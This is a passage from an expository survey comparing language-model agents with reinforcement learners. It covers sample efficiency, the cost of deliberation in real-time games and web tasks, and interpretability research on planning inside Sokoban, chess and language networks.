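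A proportional controller pushes towards a target with a force that grows with the distance from it. This works well in Meta-World, where an action sets how far the robot's hand moves. In MuJoCo, an action sets the torque on every joint, and it is hard to write rules that coordinate the joints to make a simulated animal run. Gemini wrote proportional controllers for these tasks too and kept adjusting their settings, when it probably needed a different kind of policy.

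The gridworlds were new, so they couldn't have been in Gemini's training data. Each is a 10 by 10 board on which the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 1,000 for reaching the far corner. Some cells are walls, some hold the agent in place at random, some send it back to the start and some end the episode with a penalty of 1,000. The agent sees a number for each cell but isn't told what the numbers mean.

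Gemini's programs estimated from experience what each kind of cell does, then used that estimate to plan a route before every move. Some used value iteration, which repeatedly applies Bellman's equation to every state, as in the start room. Others used Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds a shortest path by always extending the shortest route found so far. Gemini designed these model-based planners without being asked for either algorithm, and one of its first ten candidates was as good as any it wrote later.

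All the baselines were model-free, so part of the reduction in experience on these boards may come from planning with a model, which an ordinary model-based agent could also have done. The baselines also included no algorithm as sample-efficient as BBF, and PPO's Atari results show how much experience a model-free algorithm can need. However, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill helped PPO by tuning it for each board. They tried 81 combinations of settings, with three runs of each, and used the best. Someone with a new problem would also need the experience used in those runs.

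On the two unsolved boards, the agent had to visit two special cells in order before it could earn any reward at the far corner. Neither PromptPO nor the baselines discovered this. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill described the two cells in the prompt for one of these boards, Gemini wrote a nearly optimal policy.

### Learning between episodes without training

A language agent can also learn from its own experience by writing down what it finds. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, which dates from June 2025. After each episode, a language model reads the record and proposes short facts, such as the position of a hole in the ice. The harness replays the episode with each fact in the prompt and keeps the fact only if it improves the model's predictions. In the next episode, the agent looks up to about three actions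 ahead. The model proposes actions, predicts their results and estimates the value of the last state, using the stored facts at every stage. The agent learns only through these facts, since its weights never change.

Each agent had 300 steps per environment. The table shows the total reward it collected, including what it lost while learning.

| Environment | Facts and lookahead | Facts only | ReAct | Better of two lookahead methods without facts |
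|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 31.8 | 20.2 | −265.2 | −56.2 |
| Small crafting game | 150.3 | 149.7 | 92.0 | 51.4 |
| Household task A | 21.3 | 4.7 | 12.6 | 5.6 |
| Household task B | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.8 | 17.8 |
| Household task C | 19.5 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 14.2 |

Facts accounted for most of the improvement on the lake. ReAct kept falling into holes it had already found, and looking ahead doesn't help an agent that can't remember where the holes are. In two of the household tasks, an agent with facts but no lookahead did worse than plain ReAct, so it apparently needed both. The results vary a lot between runs, and the 95 percent intervals for the first two columns overlap in every environment except household task A.

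Holt and colleagues compared only language agents, so the experiment can't show how a Q-learner would do in 300 steps. The small lake has 16 squares and four moves, so a Q-learner would have only 64 values to learn and might do nearly as well as the language agents.

Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, combined written rules with training. Their agent, based on Qwen3-4B, rewrites its rules and a strategy guide between episodes, while GRPO adjusts its weights. It succeeded 97 percent of the time on the frozen lake, 84 percent in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 54 percent in Minesweeper. An untrained copy given the true rules of Minesweeper reached 26 percent, but because only one of the two was trained, the gap isn't evidence that discovered rules are better than given ones. The written rules did matter, though, since the agent barely improved at Minesweeper when the researchers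 removed the rule-writing and kept the training.

### Should pretraining count?

Wang, Wu and Xu describe their agent as starting with no prior knowledge of the games. Its list of rules was empty, but its language model, Qwen3-4B, had been trained on an enormous amount of text, which very probably included explanations of Minesweeper. Every comparison between a language agent and one that starts from random weights raises the same question of how much the language model had already learned about the task.

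To compare how much each method learns from the same data, we have to count pretraining. Opus 5 could win a badge in 45 minutes partly because people had already played Pokémon for millions of hours and written about it. Pretraining can even include the test material itself. In an early version of the maze experiment, PromptPO reproduced the standard map from memory, without internet access, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill had to draw a new one.

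They argue that the uneven comparison is still the useful one for someone with a problem to solve, who can choose a pretrained model or start from scratch, because the pretraining has already happened. If the experience consists of insulin doses given to patients, the number of doses the agent needs matters a great deal, and the amount of text it has read hardly matters. Pretraining also serves many tasks. If it uses an amount P of experience and the model goes on to learn n tasks, each task requires its own interaction plus a share P/n of the pretraining. For a model with millions of users, that share could be tiny, but we can't calculate it because there is no way to convert pages of text into steps in a game.

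Reinforcement learning also gets help that isn't counted. The full-game Pokémon agent was rewarded for reaching particular maps, which its developers chose using their knowledge of the game, and the 7 hours don't include their month of trial runs. Human scores on Atari don't account for a lifetime of seeing objects move and collide. It therefore seems best to report new interaction and prior knowledge separately. PromptPO needed much less new interaction, but its model started with a great deal of relevant knowledge, so the result is little evidence about which method learns better from the same start.

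Tests on new environments help show what kind of knowledge the model is using. It can't have memorised a route through a random board, but it can still use the general knowledge that gridworlds have walls and traps and that value iteration solves them. Unlabelled cells make that knowledge a little less useful, since the program has to find out what each one does. Prior knowledge helps least on the two unsolved boards, because nothing about them suggests that the agent must visit two cells before the goal, and there Gemini did no better than the model-free agents. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are a broader test of the same kind, and GPT-6 Astra finished most of their levels in fewer actions than people did. That result is hard to explain by memorised solutions, though the model may still have used general ideas about how games work, as the human players surely did.

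## How fast can each decide?

The games in ARC-AGI-3 don't change while the agent thinks, but traffic and auctions do, so a good decision there can come too late to be useful. The three kinds of agent do very different amounts of computation before each action, which affects how well they cope with situations that change while they decide.

### The computation behind one action

A Q-learner compares a few stored numbers, and a PPO agent passes the observation through its policy network once. According to *OptionZero* (2025), each simulation in MuZero's search normally calls the dynamics network once and the prediction network once. One move therefore takes about 100 network calls with 50 simulations, as in Atari, and about 1,600 with 800, as in board games. Playing from the policy alone takes two calls, one to encode the observation and one to produce the policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues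 found that MuZero played Ms. Pac-Man better with search than without it throughout training.

Search time grows roughly in proportion to the number of simulations. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022), which tests programs on a variant of noughts and crosses, a Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulations took about ten times as long as one with 1,000. AlphaZero was slower than the other search programs when it searched, but much faster than them when it played from its network alone.

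A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token normally needs another pass through the whole network. If it writes n tokens before acting, at v tokens per second, the delay is about n/v seconds, so a plan of 640 tokens at 64 tokens per second takes 10 seconds. A language model with 8 billion parameters also does roughly 40 times as much arithmetic per pass as Metamon, the Pokémon agent that plays without search, which has at most 200 million parameters. Writing 640 tokens therefore takes about 25,600 times as much arithmetic as Metamon does for one move.

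A language model's response time depends on the hardware, the connection and how busy the provider's servers are. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed several models in a shooting game with reasoning switched off. A small model running locally had a median response time of 65 milliseconds, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 3.2 seconds over the internet. A scripted bot almost always took 0.1 milliseconds or less. A rough estimate for a learned policy comes from the project that trained an agent to finish Pokémon Red. Training peaked at 10,000 steps per second, or 0.1 milliseconds per step, including the time to run the game. If many copies of the game ran at once, each waited longer than that for its next action.

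### How delay changes the ranking

Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, timed a rule-based program, a tree search and several language models in the same simulator. The agent has to rescue objects from a fire, a flood or a strong wind before they lose their value. The simulator normally waits for each decision, but the researchers also ran it so that it advanced 30 frames for every second the agent spent deciding, while the agent stood still. In the fire and flood tasks, where an episode lasts at most 1,500 frames, a 4-second decision uses 120 of them.

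| Agent | Seconds per decision | Value rescued, simulator waits | Value rescued, simulator keeps running | Actions per episode, simulator keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0.00 | 19% | 19% | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.54 | 37% | 25% | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 4.00 | 48% | 21% | 9 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 4.30 | 43% | 14% | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.05 | 49% | 7% | 4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet drops from first to last, and GPT-3.5 overtakes GPT-5. Tree search is affected about as badly as the language models, so the problem isn't specific to planning in words. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort, so longer deliberation would probably have increased its delay. The exact times are hard to reproduce because they depend on the companies' servers.

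Whether a longer plan is worth the wait depends on how soon the situation is likely to change. Suppose a 64-token answer is right 60 percent of the time and a 640-token plan is right 95 percent of the time. At 64 tokens per second, they take 1 second and 10 seconds. Suppose also that the situation may change at any moment, after 10 seconds on average, and that a change makes either one useless. The short answer is then both right and in time with probability 0.6 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.54, and the plan with probability 0.95 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.35. If the situation lasts 100 seconds on average, the probabilities are 0.59 for the short answer and 0.86 for the plan. They are equal when the situation lasts about 20 seconds on average.

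An agent's score also depends on what it does while it thinks. In the cooperative level of ROAR, four characters collect coins under fire. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.78 when the game waited for it, 0.13 when the game advanced every 250 milliseconds, and 0.04 when it advanced every 40 milliseconds. The scripted bot scored 0.33 or 0.34 at every speed. Each command lasts only one game step, and the character does nothing until the next command arrives. At 40 milliseconds per step, Gemini was therefore idle for about 80 steps out of 81. Its low score reflects this inactivity as well as outdated decisions.

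### A clock that counts tokens

Response times change whenever a provider upgrades its servers, so Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, measured time in tokens instead. Their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, from November 2025, moves a game forward by one step each time the agent has written a fixed number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If the agent has no action ready, the game uses a default one. There are three games, each with a score from 0 to 1:

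- In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic.
- In Snake, it eats food that disappears after a while, and must avoid hitting obstacles or its own growing body.
- In Overcooked, it makes soup with a partner that follows its own script.

Wen and colleagues compared a reactive agent with a planning agent. The reactive agent chose an action at every step of the game, using DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, to write a sequence of actions that could take several steps to finish.

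The planning agent averaged 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step but 0.05 with 4,000. The reactive agent always answered in time, so the time limit hardly affected it, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy versions of the games to 0.15 on hard ones. One position in Snake shows both problems. The reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself three steps later. The planning agent worked out that this food led to a trap, but the snake had moved two steps while it was planning, so the plan no longer fitted and the snake crashed into a wall.

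Cutting R1 off when time ran out didn't help. With the cutoff, R1 scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3, because time usually ran out before R1 had chosen a useful action.

Wen and colleagues then ran both models at the same time in a system called AgileThinker. R1 reasons continuously. Near the end of each step, V3 reads the current position and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses an action. V3 can therefore use the warning about the trap before R1 has finished its plan. AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 as time got shorter, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games got harder. It worked best when V3 had about as many tokens as it naturally uses, around 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

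AgileThinker uses more computation than either agent alone, and its measured time doesn't include the second stream of text. That is fair if only delay matters, but whoever runs the system still has to pay for both models.

The clock was also slower than most real emergencies allow. DeepSeek's models took about 0.047 seconds per token, so a step of 8,000 tokens lasted about six minutes. Wen and colleagues repeated the test with real six-minute steps, and AgileThinker again did best in all three games. In Overcooked it scored 0.89, compared with 0.57 for the reactive agent and 0 for the planning agent. R1 came out in January 2025, and newer models can reason more briefly.

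### Slowing the game down

The best evidence for current models comes from *GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, October 2026), which uses 100 small visual games built by coding agents. A model plays them from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. In one, it has to type a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving, so a key may have moved by the time the model clicks. The same game can run at normal speed, run more slowly or freeze until the model acts, so any difference in success between these settings comes from the time available, not the task.

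The table shows how many of the 100 games GPT-6 Astra passed at the hardest level, with low and very high reasoning effort.

| Speed of the game | Low effort | Very high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 4 times slower | | 17% |
| 16 times slower | | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused while the model responds | 58% | 75% |

More reasoning added 17 points when the game was paused and 1 point when it ran normally. At normal speed, the extra delay from reasoning apparently offset the benefit of Astra's better decisions.

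Response time doesn't fully explain why Astra does worse when the game keeps moving. When the game runs 64 times slower, a 10-second response takes up only 0.16 seconds of game time, which is faster than most people can react. Astra still scored 18 points lower than when the game was paused, and 16 points lower at low effort. Since the gap is similar at both levels of effort, long reasoning probably isn't the main cause. A paused game stays exactly as the model last saw it, but in a slowed game the model still has to predict, at least a little, where things will be. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks stay difficult as long as anything keeps moving.

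Weaker models had problems besides lack of time. Averaged over all five difficulty levels, GPT-6 Luna passed 6 percent of the games at normal speed and 29.8 percent when they were paused to give it unlimited time.

Attempts at normal speed were also expensive, and most failed. Astra at very high effort passed 9 percent, taking 7.2 minutes and $4.50 per attempt, or about $50 per pass. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 percent, taking 15.8 minutes and $6.40 per attempt, or $128 per pass. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, passed 9 of a random 20 in an average of 2.2 minutes. With only one person and 20 games, the 95 percent interval for that success rate is about 23 to 68 percent, but even the lower end is well above Astra's rate.

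### Three clocks

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. Its 50 tasks consist of 30 on simulated websites, such as winning an auction or buying a ticket before it sells out, and 20 games. It used three clocks. The wall clock runs in real time while the model responds, and the paused clock stops until the model has responded. The token clock advances one second for every 64 tokens, so a 640-token plan takes 10 seconds on any server.

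The table gives success rates for two of the models.

| Model and reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

More reasoning helped both models when the clock was paused and hurt them when it ran. More reasoning doesn't always hurt on a running clock, since Kimi K3's score on the token clock rose from 24 to 36 percent with more effort. But some models don't adjust their reasoning to the time they have. In a board game with a 10-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort spent 1,501 tokens and 12.5 seconds repeatedly checking coordinates, and lost its turn.

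GPT-6 Astra did best under wall-clock timing. It took about 4 seconds per decision at high effort and completed 42, 42 and 44 percent of tasks in its three runs. Tang and colleagues also counted the tasks that a model completed in all three runs, because an agent often gets only one chance at a ticket or an auction. Astra completed 18 of the 50 tasks (36 percent) in all three runs, 7 in one or two runs and 25 in none. If it had the same 43 percent chance on every task, it would complete only about 8 percent of them all three times. GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort completed 15 tasks at least once but only 3 every time, so a single run is much less useful for predicting its next result than it is for Astra.

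Tang and colleagues gave the same tasks to 27 people, with five attempts at each task. On the websites, people succeeded 7.3 percent of the time and Astra 52.2 percent. In the games, people succeeded 72 percent of the time and the best agent 31.7 percent. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average in the games, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. People needed time to apply the websites' detailed rules, while a model can take in a page of rules almost at once. The agents also received a list of the elements they could click on, as well as the screenshot. This may have helped them on the websites, so the comparison there doesn't measure thinking speed alone.

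Deciding quickly isn't enough either. In a driving game, Astra saw a gap in the road with clear space to its right, chose to wait for a second and crashed. Of the failures that Tang and colleagues could classify, 19 percent came from reasoning for too long, 13 percent from waiting or acting at the wrong moment, and 9 percent from losing track of a change. The rest had less to do with timing or were trials that ran out of time with no clearer cause. A language model classified the failures, so these shares are approximate.

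### Planning less often

AgileThinker avoids some of the delay by planning while it acts. An agent can also use each plan for more actions. If a plan takes 10 seconds to write and covers 25 actions, it adds an average of 0.4 seconds per action, though the agent still waits 10 seconds at the start.

Zheng and colleagues tried this in their rescue tasks. A language model wrote an ordered list of objects to save, and ordinary software carried it out. The software discarded the list when too much had changed, based on the time passed, the agent's movement, and changes to the objects and the hazard. Reusing the list cut the average delay to 0.40 seconds per decision. The agent rescued 40 percent of the value, compared with 21 percent when GPT-5 made every decision. Deciding less often also stopped the agent from constantly changing its target, which had wasted a lot of GPT-5's time.

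Some of this gain probably came from training. The planner was apparently GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from GPT-5, and fine-tuning alone had raised GPT-3.5 from 25 to 35 percent. Zheng and colleagues then added a second model that checked the current action in the background and corrected it when necessary. With this check, the planner reached 44 percent. The same kind of check raised the simple rule-based program from 19 to 37 percent. This is stronger evidence that reflection during action helps, although the checking model was fine-tuned too.

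The agent that Paglieri and colleagues trained goes further, because it learned when a new plan was worthwhile. Adding reasoning steps to the harness slows decisions. In ROAR, Wang and colleagues put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a ReAct-style harness, which raised its median response time from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. Gemini played better with the harness than without it when the game waited for its response, but worse when the game advanced every 40 milliseconds. A small local model, whose delay rose only from 97 to 186 milliseconds, still played better with the harness when the game advanced every 250 milliseconds.

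### Turning a plan into something fast

The agent can also plan in advance and leave the fast decisions to something simpler. Dreamer trains a policy in imagination and then acts without lookahead. In PromptPO, Gemini writes a program that plays without further help. Robots can combine a slow language planner with fast learned skills, which a later section covers.

When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra run code, its success rate at normal speed rose from 9 to 31 percent. In the game with the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key by matching its image and clicked on it within 200 milliseconds. In another game, its script tracked the markers on a set of turning gears and released a clutch at the right moment. Astra decided what to do and wrote it into a script, which did the watching and clicking. The weaker Luna improved only from 1 to 5 percent.

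Astra with code still scored far below the 75 percent it achieved when the games were paused. A script works only if the model can specify in advance what to look for and how to respond. Wen and colleagues had found the same limit with R1. R1's programs helped in Freeway, where a simple algorithm can find a safe route, but in Snake and Overcooked they did worse than plans that listed the actions directly.

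*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models on six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. Its fast model, Jev, scores a list of possible actions instead of writing text. Jev took 0.52 seconds per response and cost about 1 cent per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol took 19 seconds and cost 51 cents. Sol did better than Jev in five of the six games when the games paused for each decision. When the games kept running, Sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. A slow model can instead write advice for a faster one.

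Pan and colleagues then had Sol study Jev's failures between games. Sol tried other moves from saved positions, with the game paused or slowed down, and wrote short instructions for Jev. They kept only instructions that raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev averaged 24.2 on new tasks without help from Sol during play. The process cost $24.39, about as much as having Sol play 48 tasks itself.

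Jev's score didn't improve when Sol skipped the practice and wrote instructions only from records of Jev's failures. So the method needs an environment that Sol can pause and return to an earlier state, which is easy to arrange in a game but often impossible with a physical machine.

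## Do trained networks form plans that they never write down?

A trained policy network can choose an action almost instantly, without searching or writing anything. Each choice still involves a great deal of calculation, and some of it could concern what happens later. Guez and colleagues suspected that their model-free network was planning in this way because it did better with more time to compute. Researchers have since looked inside networks of this kind. They have a fairly good understanding of one small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, a partial understanding of a chess network, and much less understanding of language models.

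### Reading a network and changing it

As a network processes an input, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate model that predicts something from these activations. To build one for the start room, we would record the activations g at the start of many episodes and note whether the agent later opened the chest. We would fit weights w so that the score w · g is high for the episodes where it did and low for the others. If the probe also predicts well on new episodes, the activations contain information about whether the agent will open the chest.

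A probe that correctly predicts that an agent will open a chest doesn't show that the agent plans to open it. An agent that picks up the key out of habit also ends up at the chest, so a probe that detects the habit will make the same prediction. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later numbers, but writing them takes no planning. The probe may also calculate something that the network never calculates. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on a network with random weights, and compare the results. Even a probe that passes this check may be reading information that the network doesn't use.

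Researchers test whether a network uses information in its activations by changing them while it runs and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected. They can add w to push the activations towards "will open the chest", or set some activations to zero. In activation patching, they replace some activations with those from a run on a different input. Any large change can disrupt a network, so a drop in performance is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if the agent competently carries out a different plan and random changes of the same size rarely make it do so.

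### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. It can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network of Guez and colleagues has three layers, which it runs three times before every move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds a number for every square of the grid, so researchers can look for a plan about a square in the numbers for that square.

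In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of this type with 1.29 million parameters. Their best probe read the activations at one square and predicted which way a box would move from there, if at all. It got at least 90 percent of box moves right 50 steps in advance. They scored predictions with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the cases it looks for and gives few false positives. They also used this probe and three others to change the network's activations in difficult levels.

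| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1) | Interventions that worked, average | Interventions that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box from each square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent from each square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| The next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| The next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average is low even for the box probe, partly because the network is hard to steer into moves that would obviously ruin the level. The best-case score allows for this by counting a success if any alternative direction works without ruining the level. A probe's predictive accuracy can be misleading. The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but changing what it read hardly affected the agent.

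The network had also learned to give itself more time to plan. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward by 0.1. Most of these circles came in the first few steps of a level, and the plan that the probe decoded improved about 60 percent faster during the circles than during other steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network process the first position for six extra steps before moving, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

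Bush, Chung and colleagues, working at the same time, published a more direct test in April 2025, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They built 200 levels in which the agent had a short and a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which a box had a short and a long route to a target. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and its vector for the correct direction to the first square of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

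This worked in 90 to 99 percent of the levels that tested the agent's route and 56 to 81 percent of those that tested a box's route, depending on which layer the researchers changed. Vectors from untrained probes worked in no more than 34 percent of levels on average. The agent still played well, but it followed the plan the researchers had put in.

Bush and colleagues also observed how the plans formed. Paths appeared to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they met. Sometimes the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. This description rests on examples, but two measurements support it. The plan became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting. During training, the agent started to benefit from extra time at about the point when its plans became readable.

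### How the network builds the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) moved from studying what the network represents to how it computes those representations. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them store paths. One channel, for example, has high activations on squares from which a box will go right. The other 37 mostly hold shorter-term information, such as the next action, though the researchers couldn't find a pattern in 21 of them.

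To test this division, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other channels. There are more path channels than other channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3 percent.

The network builds its paths with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies at every square:

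1. The first kernels mark squares beside the boxes, the targets and the agent as possible beginnings or ends of a path.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each path a little at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Kernels that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn, so the network turns mainly when it has to.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers at the end of a blocked path. The extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path take over.
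4. If two paths would send a box in different directions from the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

The second step uses the game's rule that a box pushed to the right moves one square to the right. The network has therefore learned part of a transition function, although it was never trained to predict the next state.

The researchers tested predictions from this account. Making the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong should help the network hold longer paths together, and with this change it solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards (including the outer walls). Changing the channels directly also controlled the agent better than the earlier probes had. For the channels about the agent's own movement, this worked 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for the corresponding probe. The probes had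 apparently put some weight on channels that only happened to vary with the plan.

It is less clear whether to call this a search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reserved that word for generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best, and they tentatively concluded that the network did not do this. The later study did find competition between paths, but the strength of a path doesn't measure the return it would bring. The network usually prefers a shorter path because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The network is good at connecting boxes to targets, but these experiments don't test whether it could weigh a nearby coin worth 1 against a distant chest worth 10.

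### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the engine's policy network alone. This network has 109 million parameters, about 84 times as many as the Sokoban player, and reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess without search. It also keeps separate activations for each square.

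The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. For activation patching, the researchers altered one detail of the position in a way that changed Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied Leela's activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time.

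In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55. A single attention head, a component that passes information between squares, carries much of the information about the third move to the first. Setting one number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

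A probe also predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights. These figures come from difficult puzzles with a single best line, all of which the network solved, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The traces get weaker for moves further ahead. A probe for the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, had low accuracy but still beat one trained on a random network. In another 609 puzzles, the player had two lines that were about equally good. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as we would expect if it took both into account. Cruz acknowledges that these methods can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated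 pattern matching. That distinction may matter less than it seems, since a network that recognises patterns among future moves is already using information about them.

### When the plan loses

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose a worse move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found which move the same chess network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move, but the final layers replaced it with a worse one. Their filters yielded 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

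The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square had the same unusual influence, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. But 87 percent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Later layers gave more weight to safety, such as protecting the player's own king.

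To test whether this caution caused the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. Puzzles contain far more winning sacrifices than normal games do, so the same change could easily make the network play worse overall.

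Leela's policy network is trained to match the results of tree searches. When the researchers ran such a search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1 percent of the visits on average, so the training objective didn't cause the errors. The network had probably learned to be cautious in a way that works in most games, and applied that caution where it doesn't work. So a researcher who found only the look-ahead would have mispredicted the network's move in all of these puzzles.

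### Words that a language model settles on early

The equivalent in a language model is planning the text itself, so that a word planned for later influences the words before it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tests for this influence by subtracting the later word's representation and having the model regenerate the passage. Hanna and Ameisen also require the representation to cause the later word itself.

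The simplest example is the choice between "a" and "an". A model completing a sentence about someone who handles financial records has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right. Its activations represented "accountant" before it had written the article. Setting that representation to zero made "an" less likely, and strengthening it helped models that had got the article wrong. These changes had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", so the models seem to use the planned word mainly when the more common article would be wrong.

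This planning spans two words, and rhyme can test planning over a longer span. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line that ended in "grab it". The model represented "rabbit" before it began the next line, and changing this representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for this kind of planning in Qwen-3 and found little. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they didn't shape the rest of the line to fit it.

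Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But when the researchers patched in activations there from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, 63 percent of the time at the most effective layer. Patching at the line break had little effect on the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B. Their rhymes changed only when the researchers patched the last word of the first line.

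So two of the three successful probes had found information that the model didn't use at that point. Those models may still plan a rhyme, but select the word later, using the first line as they write. The 63 percent figure is also imprecise, because it comes from five pairs of prompts and has a 95 percent interval of 48 to 78 percent.

How far ahead a model plans also seems to depend on what it is writing. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) studied artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary text, and found that the planning horizon varied by task. It also found that models keep information about correct continuations they don't go on to use, which they would need if they were comparing several paths.

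### Does a planner learn the rules?

In Sokoban, the network learned part of the game's rules while learning to win. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, June 2026) tested whether language models do the same when they learn from example plans. The models were versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Blocksworld and a simple delivery problem. The training plans came from random moves, random moves that never returned to an earlier state, or a conventional planner that found good solutions.

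A probe could determine almost perfectly whether the next action was allowed, regardless of which plans the model was trained on. Facts about the state were harder to decode. In the model trained on random moves, a probe could detect whether the robot arm was empty but was much worse at identifying which block was on which.

The probabilities that the models gave to actions supported a different conclusion. The second column of the table shows how often a model ranked every permitted next action above every forbidden one. The other columns show how often its plan reached the goal in Blocksworld. The models had trained on problems with three to five blocks.

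| Training plans | Permitted actions all ranked first | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 80% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves, no returns | 36% | 99% | 53% | 0% |
| Conventional planner | 9% | 100% | 59% | 6% |

The model with the best ranking was the worst at larger problems. This can happen because a model trained on short random walks may learn which moves are allowed without learning how to reach a distant goal. A model that has seen only good plans isn't trained to give a pointless action a high probability, even if the action is permitted, so a poor ranking doesn't prove that the model hasn't learned the rules.

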